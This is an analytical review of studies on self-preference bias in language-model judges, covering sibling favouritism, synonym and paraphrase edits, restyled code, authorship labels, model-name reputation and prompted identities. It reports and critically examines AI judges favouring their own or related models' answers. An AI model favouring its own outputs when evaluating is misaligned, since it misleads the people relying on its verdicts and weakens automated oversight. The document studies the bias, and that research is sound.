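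The solution is $o \approx 1.4$ and $s \approx 1.2$. If judges had favoured only themselves, $s$ would be zero and the family figure would be about 0.61. So if both averages give each model equal weight, judges seem to have favoured a sibling's answers almost as much as their own. Self-recognition can't easily explain that unless the models mistook their siblings' answers for their own. Familiar wording, shared medical opinions or shared ideas about what makes a good answer could explain it. There are no physicians' verdicts yet, so it's also possible that some families judge quality better than the rest of the panel.

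The family ratios in the rubric study show a similar pattern, but they also suggest that family preference may have little to do with liking. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked failures in its own code 1.71 times as often as in unrelated models' code, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet's code was 1.70. On HealthBench, the two Llama 4 judges were harsher on their own outputs than on unrelated models' outputs, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, and about as harsh on each other's, at 0.78 and 0.72. GPT-OSS 120B had a ratio of 5.97 for its own code and 8.95 for GPT-5's. A judge that favoured text because it recognised the text as its own should have a higher ratio for its own. GPT-OSS may have overlooked more of GPT-5's failures because they were subtler, because the two models share blind spots, or both.

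The evidence for sibling preference is mixed. In Laurito and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text slightly less often than the two-way model would predict, by 2.2 points on average. This test covers only one pair of models, and Żatuchin says it has almost no statistical power. He also cites Philipp and colleagues (2026), who used physicians' verdicts on clinical questions as the standard and found that judges favoured their siblings by 6.6 points in the GPT line and 11.5 in the Gemma line.

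#### Similar models from different developers

Shared ancestry may matter only because it makes models alike. According to *Who Judges Matters*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour functionally similar models, meaning ones that behave like them, whoever built them. The rubric study describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) showing that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated, which pick up some of the judges' habits.

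Both findings are easier to explain by familiarity or shared belief than by recognition. A judge that favours text resembling its own will favour its own answers most, its siblings' less, and those of an unrelated but similar model less still, whether or not it knows who wrote them. Recognition could produce the same gradient if judges mistake similar text for their own more often than dissimilar text. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know which of these other models' answers the judges believed they had written. The rubric study asked nine of its judges whether they had written each output, but it reports how their replies relate to bias only for each judge's own outputs.

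## What happens when answers are reworded, paraphrased or restyled

Each model supplies both the style and the content of its answers, so sorting existing answers by predictability or author can't separate the two. Researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. Panickssery and colleagues suggested doing this by paraphrasing, and Mahbub and Feng tried several versions of the idea.

The judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model first answered 2,086 QuALITY questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words, picking one of four options and writing a short explanation. Each then judged which answer in a pair was correct, with the passage in view. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one right answer. They showed each pair in both orders and dropped any verdict that changed with the order.

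DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its pairs, although that answer was right in only 66%, while the weaker judges underrated their own answers. The researchers focused on pairs where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. In those pairs, only the three larger judges showed a marked tendency to stick to their own answers. This fits the control experiment by Roytburg and colleagues, in which the two smallest of these judges favoured other models' wrong QuALITY answers at least as much as their own.

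In a separate prompt, the judges said which answer in each pair they had written. Across 6,669 losing cases, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63. If a judge claimed its own answer about half the time and preferred it about half the time, that correlation would mean it picked the same answer for both questions in roughly four cases out of five.

That correlation could arise even if authorship doesn't affect the verdict. A judge that picked option C when it answered the question itself has good reason to judge an answer of C correct, and also to say that it probably wrote that answer.

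### Replacing two words

In the first manipulation, Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't one of the five judges, replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Recognition fell in the losing cases, most clearly for the stronger judges, and the judges chose the rival's correct answer more often. The researchers then repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts in losing cases, original | After synonyms | Own answer recognised, original | After synonyms |
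|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Every judge changed in the direction that the recognition account predicts, but the sizes of the changes don't fit it well. If the edit works only by stopping the judge from recognising its answer, each lost recognition can change at most one verdict. Mistral's recognition fell by 1.2 points, while its votes for its own wrong answers fell by 6.7 points. The comparison is rough, because the recognition figures cover all pairs and the verdicts cover only losing cases. Mistral also voted for its own answers in 73% of its losing cases, even though it rarely identified them as its own.

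To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, each judge also assessed edited answers in pairs written by two other models. All the judges reacted more strongly to edits in their own answers. Thirty hired annotators compared 500 answers with their edited versions, five annotators to each, and showed no detectable preference. With 2,500 judgements, that test would probably have detected a gap of more than about four points.

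The edit also affected cases where the judge was right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. We would expect this if the edit takes votes away from the judge's own answer whether or not it is correct. DeepSeek-V3 was right in about two-thirds of its pairs, so removing self-votes at the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong would reverse about two correct verdicts for every mistake it fixed.

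### The connection with detecting machine-written text

Mahbub and Feng took the idea of small edits from research on detecting machine-written text. *DetectGPT* (2023) rests on the hypothesis that slight rewrites of a model's own text usually make it less probable under that model, while rewrites of human text can make it more or less probable. The method makes about a hundred slight rewrites of a passage with another model, scores them all, and compares. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a later method designed to be more efficient, writes the comparison as

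$$d(x) = \ln p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\ln p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

where $x$ is the passage, $p$ is the probability that the suspected model gives it and $\tilde{x}$ stands for the rewrites. Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −20 and its rewrites average −26. The difference of 6 suggests that the model wrote it. If another passage scores −35 and its rewrites average −35.5, the difference of 0.5 suggests that it didn't.

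The score is closely related to perplexity. The log-probability of a text with $m$ tokens is $-m \ln \text{PPL}$, so for rewrites of the same length

$$d(x) = m\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\ln\frac{\text{PPL}(\tilde{x})}{\text{PPL}(x)}\right]$$

Synonym replacement is the same kind of edit, so judges' stronger reaction to edits in their own answers fits the familiarity account as well as the recognition account. QuALITY explanations are short, so replacing two words could raise their perplexity noticeably.

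Mahbub and Feng measured recognition and preference but not perplexity. A decisive version of the experiment would also record the judge's perplexity on every answer before and after the edit. It would do this inside the judging prompt, because how a model processes its own text depends on where the text appears. For each word, the experimenter could choose one synonym that is about as probable under the judge model as the original and one that is much less probable. If only the improbable synonyms reduced the judge's preference, even where both kinds reduced recognition equally, familiarity would be the better explanation. If the probable synonyms also reduced preference, but only for answers the judge no longer identified as its own, recognition would be the better explanation.

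### When the judge rewrites its rival

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, keeping its meaning, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording. Judges became better at recognising the answer they had written, and harmful self-preference rose, with judges choosing their own answer more often when it should have lost. This surprised Mahbub and Feng, who had reasoned that if removing a little of the judge's style reduces self-preference, removing the whole difference in style should reduce it further.

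This counts against the purely stylistic version of the familiarity account, which predicts that the preference shrinks towards zero. Some preference could remain because the judge finds the rival's conclusion improbable, but it should still be smaller than the original one.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that when answers don't differ in style, a judge chooses the one that matches its beliefs and identifies itself as the author. If so, the recognition account holds only if a judge can recognise itself by its opinions.

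Another possibility is that the judge weakened the rival's explanation while rewriting it, especially if it thought the explanation was wrong. The researchers had people compare the synonym edits with the originals, but they report no such check for the paraphrases and no test with outside judges.

Dropping verdicts that change with answer order could also raise measured self-preference. Suppose that in 100 losing cases a judge chooses its own answer in both orders 60 times, the rival's 20 times, and whichever answer is in a particular position the other 20 times. Once those last 20 are dropped, its self-preference is 75%. Paraphrasing makes the answers more alike, so the judge might now go by position 50 times, choose its own answer 40 times and choose the rival's 10 times. Its self-preference rises to 80%, although its votes for itself over both orders fall from 140 of 200 to 130. Reporting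 how many verdicts were dropped after each manipulation would show whether this happened.

### Agreement and recognition

Self-recognition as defined so far can rest on any cue, including agreement with the answer. A judge that correctly infers "I would have chosen C, so this one is mine" therefore recognises its answer, just as a person might recognise their own unsigned article by its opinions.

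The recognition account claims that a judge favours an answer because it identifies the answer as its own. A student who chose C in an exam and later sees two anonymous papers, one answering C and the other B, will probably say that C is right and that the paper with C looks like their own. They favour C because they believe it, and would favour it equally in a stranger's handwriting. If judges work like this, belief causes both the preference and the claim of authorship, so the two will be correlated even though neither affects the other.

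There is independent evidence that judges reward agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how likely they are to pick the same options on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

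Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.5 on average, on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right option with probability 0.25 and on a wrong one with probability 0.25 × 1/3, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.33. If the two models agree half the time, $\kappa$ is 0.25.

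Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for the marked model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

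The similarity measure uses only the probabilities that the models give to the multiple-choice options, so the wording of the free-text answers does not affect it. Shared belief is therefore a natural explanation, since a judge that would make the same mistake is unlikely to mark it wrong. Familiarity could also contribute, because models that make similar mistakes often have similar training and may write alike.

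Agreement can't fully explain self-preference either. On other tasks, Roytburg and colleagues found that some judges still favoured their own version of a mistake that another model had also made. Content alone may not be enough for a judge to recognise its own answers. When Chae and colleagues removed style completely, each model's choices kept a pattern that statistical analysis could detect, but it may have been too faint for the judge to notice.

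### Setting style against belief

Mahbub and Feng also put style and belief in conflict by swapping the explanations between the two answers. When the judge's own option was wrong, it had to choose between that option in unfamiliar wording and the right option in familiar wording.

The three stronger judges chose the right option more often when their own model had written the explanation for it. The weaker judges instead chose their own wrong option more often when a rival had explained it. The researchers take the first result as a sign that stronger models recognise and prefer their own writing, even when it contradicts their earlier choice, and attribute the second to shared belief.

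A difference in writing quality would explain both results more simply. The stronger model probably writes the more convincing explanation, so judges that favoured the better explanation, whoever wrote it, would produce this split. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge they didn't control for persuasiveness, tone or length. Showing the same mixed pairs to outside judges would help test this, since they should share a preference for good explanations but not one for the first judge's style.

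### Restyling code

For their last test, Mahbub and Feng used MBPP+, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and all the cases were losing ones. Qwen3-Coder rewrote the judge's faulty program in a different style, for instance by turning a step-by-step loop into a single expression. It left the comments alone, and the researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original's on the tests. The results for Llama 3.3 70B, by rival, are:

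| Rival | Correct verdicts, original | Restyled | Own code recognised, original | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.7% | 54.6% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 13.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

Restyling made the judge more accurate against five of the six rivals. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three and stayed the same against the others. The groups are very small, though, and changing one verdict in six would produce the rise from 66.7% to 83.3%.

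The researchers emphasise that restyling reduced recognition and improved accuracy, but across all 12 combinations of judge and rival, the correlation between the two changes is close to zero. The largest gain in accuracy, against GPT-3.5, came with no fall in recognition.

The recognition rates are also hard to reconcile with the recognition account. When asked which program it had written, Llama 3.3 picked its own over GPT-4o's only 6.9% of the time. Yet it voted for its own faulty program in 61% of these cases. If it favoured whatever it believed it had written, it should have voted for GPT-4o's. The results fit better with a preference for familiar code that doesn't affect which program the model claims to have written. It's also possible that Qwen3-Coder, a much stronger programmer, wrote the faulty logic more clearly, which made the bug easier to spot.

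### Rewriting both answers in one style

*Beyond the Surface* tests style on open-ended requests, where no answer key exists. It uses a score based on gold judgments, the combined verdicts of three models unrelated to the judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). If $\delta$ is the quality advantage of the judge's answer and $b$ the judge's bias towards it, the score is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

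where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. In practice, it is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its own answer minus the share on which the gold judges pick it. People agreed with the gold verdicts on 74% of a sample.

The same bias produces a smaller bias score when the judge's answers are much better than its rival's. With $b$ = 1, the score is 23 points (73% minus 50%) if the answers are equally good, but only 3 points (98% minus 95%) if the judge has a large advantage ($\delta$ = 3). A strong model's bias score may therefore be small partly because its percentage was already close to 100%.

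The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in an "attractive" style, and then in a "humorous" one. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges for this test. Each pair consisted of a large and a small model from the same family. The table gives the judge's share of votes for itself, minus the gold judges' share, and the resulting score:

| Judge | Original | Attractive | Humorous |
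|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 72.5 − 69.2 = 3.3 | 58.8 − 57.4 = 1.4 | 57.0 − 58.8 = −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 49.5 − 30.8 = 18.7 | 49.8 − 42.6 = 7.2 | 48.6 − 41.2 = 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 57.4 − 53.3 = 4.1 | 56.1 − 49.7 = 6.4 | 54.8 − 53.8 = 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 51.5 − 46.7 = 4.8 | 46.8 − 50.3 = −3.5 | 47.5 − 46.2 = 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 70.9 − 68.9 = 2.0 | 56.0 − 57.5 = −1.5 | 56.0 − 54.9 = 1.1 |
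| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 39.7 − 31.1 = 8.6 | 50.8 − 42.5 = 8.3 | 52.7 − 45.1 = 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat | 69.7 − 67.7 = 2.0 | 65.1 − 59.3 = 5.8 | 57.6 − 56.4 = 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 40.7 − 32.3 = 8.4 | 46.4 − 40.7 = 5.7 | 49.5 − 43.6 = 5.9 |

The average self-preference score falls from 6.5 points to 3.7 in the attractive style and 3.0 in the humorous one. The researchers conclude that a uniform style reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it, and that content may account for the rest.

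However, the largest fall came from a change in the gold judges' ratings, not in the judge's own voting. The Llama 3.1 8B base model voted for itself about half the time in all three styles, but its score dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 because the gold judges came to rate its answers more highly. Random voting would have lowered the score from 19.2 to 7.4. The small chat models voted for themselves more often after the rewriting, and their scores held steady or fell only because the gold share rose as well.

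Rewriting seems to have narrowed the quality gap between the large and small models, or at least the gap the gold judges could detect. The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts to check that the rewritten answers kept their meaning, but two answers can mean much the same and differ in quality. Most of the changes are also within the margin of error, which is nearly five points on the score if a judge and the gold judges disagree on 30% of 500 prompts.

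This result needn't conflict with the rise that Mahbub and Feng found. A QuALITY question has one right option, so when two answers reach different conclusions, the judge can agree or disagree with each, even if their wording is similar. Two replies to an open-ended request often don't contradict each other, so shared belief can affect the judge's choice less.

### Training two judges on the same data

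*Beyond the Surface* also changes the judges instead of the texts, by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations with the same settings. When the two models judged each other's answers against their own, this training lowered Llama's bias score from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The chat versions released by Meta and Alibaba, which had different training, scored 6.1 and 7.6.

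Shared training data should make the two models write alike, find each other's text predictable, mistake each other's answers for their own and hold similar opinions. Explanations based on familiarity, recognition and shared belief therefore all predict the fall in bias. As with the restyled answers, though, Llama's own votes hardly changed. It chose itself 44.4% of the time before the training and 45.8% after, while the gold judges' share of votes for its answers rose from 33.9% to 43.7%. Llama's bias score fell because its answers had improved relative to Qwen's.

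## Answers without a writing style, and answers with authorship labels

Rewriting two answers in one style may leave traces of their original wording. Chae and colleagues instead had ten models choose items from a fixed list and then judge one another's choices, so wording could not reveal which model had made a choice.

The list contained 200 story constraints, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 as the most useful for writing one story. Each model repeated the task 30 times, giving 300 selections in all.

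It was still often possible to tell which model had made a selection. Two random selections of 20 items from 200 share about two items. Any two of GPT-5.5's selections typically shared 11 or 12, while Mistral Large 3's shared fewer than three. Chae and colleagues built a simple classifier that compares a selection with the other 299 and attributes it to the model most common among the five closest matches. It was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy varied widely between models, and it identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only three of Mistral's.

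### Blind scores

Each judge scored all 300 selections three times without being told who had made them. The scores ran from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how far the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). These are the averages over the four:

| Judge | Own selections | Others' selections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
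| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Kimi K2.6 seems to favour itself by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model. It works much like the equation that Żatuchin used to estimate the own-model premium, with an adjustment for each judge and each picker, plus one for each selection because the judges scored it repeatedly:

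$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\cdot\text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{picker}} + w_{\text{selection}} + e$$

Here $\beta_S$ is the extra score that judges give their own selections, for which "self" is 1, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the three adjustments.

With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was +0.181. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 hardly distinguished between selections. In every dimension, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. Without these two judges, $\beta_S$ fell to +0.003.

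That drop comes from Llama's and Mistral's selections, which the other eight judges still scored. Leaving the two out as judges raises the average gap from 0.18 to 0.23, because theirs were the smallest in the table. For a gap of 0.23 to vanish after the adjustment for pickers, those eight must have scored Llama's and Mistral's selections about one point below the rest. Llama and Mistral gave their own weak selections the same high marks they gave everything else, and the equation counted the difference as self-preference. This is an example of the artefact account, since a judge that can't tell good from bad will overrate its own poor work without favouring it.

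Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears once quality and severity are controlled for. Their results support this only for the average judge, and only weakly. When they kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary by judge, the average was again +0.181, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to +0.44. Judges varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Some may therefore favour their own selections while others mark theirs down, as Yang and colleagues found with written answers.

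### The same selections with a claim of authorship

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge they found 40 pairs, one selection by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then scored each selection on its own, once with a sentence calling it "your own selection" and once with a sentence attributing it to "another language model". This makes a two-by-two design, which crosses the real picker with the stated one. The average scores were:

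| Real picker | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

Labelling a pick as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and all ten judges gave higher scores under that label. Who had actually made the pick had almost no effect. The label's effect was largest for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53), and smaller for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

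Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with each judge's blind scores. Six judges raised their scores under one label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, under the "own" label. GPT-5.5 only lowered them, under the "other" label, and Llama lowered them under both. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted about 0.28, so most of the effect came from lower scores for selections labelled as another model's.

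Part of that penalty may be unrelated to the distinction between self and other. Chae and colleagues cite Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), who found that judges preferred text attributed to an expert or a human over text attributed to a language model. The label "another language model" could therefore be unflattering whoever reads it. Testing a label such as "a human writer" would have helped to check this. The comparison with blind scores is also rough, because the label sentence in Chae and colleagues' printed example includes the purpose of the selection, which the blind prompt omits.

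To see whether the effect extends to ordinary writing, Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals, then had a model outside the panel rewrite them in one style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, a smaller effect relative to the scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so judges were not simply favouring anything labelled as their own. They seem to have expected their own proposals to be bolder and harder to carry out.

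### Whether this favours recognition over familiarity

Chae and colleagues argue that the two experiments together count against the familiarity account. A judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, they reason, so a judge that rewards familiarity should have preferred them even without labels. The recognition account can explain both results. Without labels, the trace of authorship in a selection may be too faint for the judge to notice, and in the second experiment the labels supply the authorship that the judge couldn't infer.

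The first step of this argument is weak because nobody measured perplexity. The sentences came from a shared list, in an order that changed with every run. Picking a constraint as useful for a story doesn't show that a model finds the sentence predictable, and it might pick one because it is unusual. If the judge's own selections were no more predictable to it than the others, the familiarity account also predicts no blind preference. The scoring guide also gives low originality marks to familiar story patterns. Judges did score their own selections slightly lower on originality (−0.13 without the two undiscriminating judges), though this effect wasn't robust either. If it is real, familiarity was present and lowered their scores.

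The blind result may be more informative about shared belief. We might expect a model to rate highly the 20 constraints it chose as most useful, whatever their wording. On average the judges didn't, which suggests that having the same taste as the picker is not enough to produce self-preference in this task. But the pickers chose for usefulness and the judges scored other qualities. Some models' taste also wasn't very stable, as Mistral's selections show.

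The label result is stronger evidence against familiarity, because the selection stays the same when the label changes. The label can still alter perplexity, which depends on the prompt. The words "your own selection" make a list the judge would have chosen more predictable and a list it wouldn't have chosen less predictable. If this explained the result, the "own" label should help the judge's real selections more than other models' selections, but the two differences in the table are practically identical.

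Judges could still reward familiar text when there is no label, but the second experiment couldn't have detected this, because Chae and colleagues matched the pairs by blind score. Suppose a judge's own selection deserves 4.2 and gets another 0.3 for familiarity. Its blind score is 4.5, so it is paired with another model's selection that also scored 4.5. Familiarity still adds 0.3 in the labelled stage, so the two selections still score the same, and who actually made the selection appears to make no difference.

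If the 0.3 had come from recognition instead, the label would have replaced the judge's own guess about authorship, and the judge's own selection would have scored 0.3 less than its partner under the same label. The judges' own selections scored 0.01 to 0.02 more. The matched pairs therefore give no evidence that judges were recognising their selections in the blind stage, and nobody asked them whether they could. The experiments support only one part of the recognition account, that a judge favours what it takes to be its own.

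The label effect still matters when the prompt indicates who wrote an answer. In self-refinement, for instance, a model is often told that the draft it is grading is its own.

### Labels that name a model

Real model names carry reputations, which is one reason to doubt the 2024 label swap by Panickssery and colleagues. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that judges may give higher scores to results labelled "gpt-4". *BiasScope* (2026) lists scoring identical content differently under a well-known name as a separate bias.

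Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, show how large the reputation effect can be. GPT-4o (which they call ChatGPT), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles. The same models then chose the best post for each title with no names, with true names, and with the names rotated in two different ways. The table gives the share of each judge's votes that went to the posts it had really written:

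| Judge | No names | Under its own name | Under another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as Gemini |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as Claude |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as ChatGPT, 18.5% as Gemini |

When the posts had no author names, each judge chose its own more often than the 33% expected from guessing. Labelling a judge's posts with its own name increased this preference only for Claude. Gemini nearly stopped choosing its own posts when they were labelled Gemini, but chose them again when they were labelled Claude.

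Saraf and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that, when the names were false, judges consistently favoured the posts they believed to be their own. When Gemini gave 51.4% of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", the posts labelled "Gemini" were ChatGPT's, and a judge that favoured what it believed to be its own work would have chosen those. The figures fit much better with their other finding, that the name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging.

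We can separate the two effects by asking how judges with no stake respond to the same name. Let $\rho_n$ be the shift that the name $n$ produces in any judge, and $s$ the extra shift when the name is the judge's own:

$$\text{shift} = \rho_n + s\cdot[\,n \text{ is the judge's name}\,]$$

Showing the true author names raised Claude's vote for its own posts by 13.3 points and ChatGPT's vote for Claude's posts by 11 points. If the 11 points measure the effect of the name itself, self-preference accounts for only about two of Claude's 13.3 points. With ten titles and three judges, an estimate that small is indistinguishable from zero.

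Comparing a judge with outside judges who see the same names cancels the effect of a shared reputation in the same way. On that measure, showing names to the medical judges in Ansari and colleagues' study slightly reduced their self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

### Telling a model who it is

A name can work as a label for "self" only if the judge connects the name with itself, and many models don't. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o named itself correctly on the ChatGPT website, where hidden instructions tell it what it is. OpenAI's programming interface, which researchers normally use, doesn't include those instructions. When asked there which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o usually replied that it was based on Claude 2.0. Four newer reasoning models nearly always named the correct model family.

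Lehr and colleagues used this gap to change a model's identity while keeping the model the same. They gave it eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words and asked it to write one of two model names after each. With no stated identity, GPT-4o showed no preference between its own name and a rival's. They then added one line to the instructions, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", or the equivalent for the rival. The table gives the share of words that the model sorted in favour of its real name:

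| Model | Rival name | Told its real identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

Lehr and colleagues made up Kingo, so the models could have no earlier associations with the name, and its reputation can't explain why they preferred it once they were told it was theirs.

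The near-total shares probably exaggerate the strength of the preference. The model sorts all 16 words in one reply, so a slight lean on the first few can settle the rest. A more realistic test asked for ratings, and the differences there were much smaller. GPT-4o rated the safety of a proposed medical chatbot on a seven-point scale, where the description named either GPT or Gemini as the model behind it:

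| GPT-4o's stated identity | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

This design can separate reputation from self-preference because the names stay the same while the judge's stated identity changes. GPT-4o gave the GPT chatbot 0.15 points more when told it was ChatGPT and 0.55 points less when told it was Gemini. The equation above then gives 0.35 points for a match with the judge's stated identity and 0.20 points for Gemini's name, whichever identity GPT-4o was given. The 0.35-point effect is close to the one Chae and colleagues found with anonymous labels.

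Lehr and colleagues argue that the model wasn't only playing a part, because instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. That isn't conclusive, since a model could follow those instructions and still speak as a loyal product of the company named in its prompt. Either way, the preference depended on a sentence in the prompt, and no model compared an answer it had written with a rival's in any of the 72 experiments.
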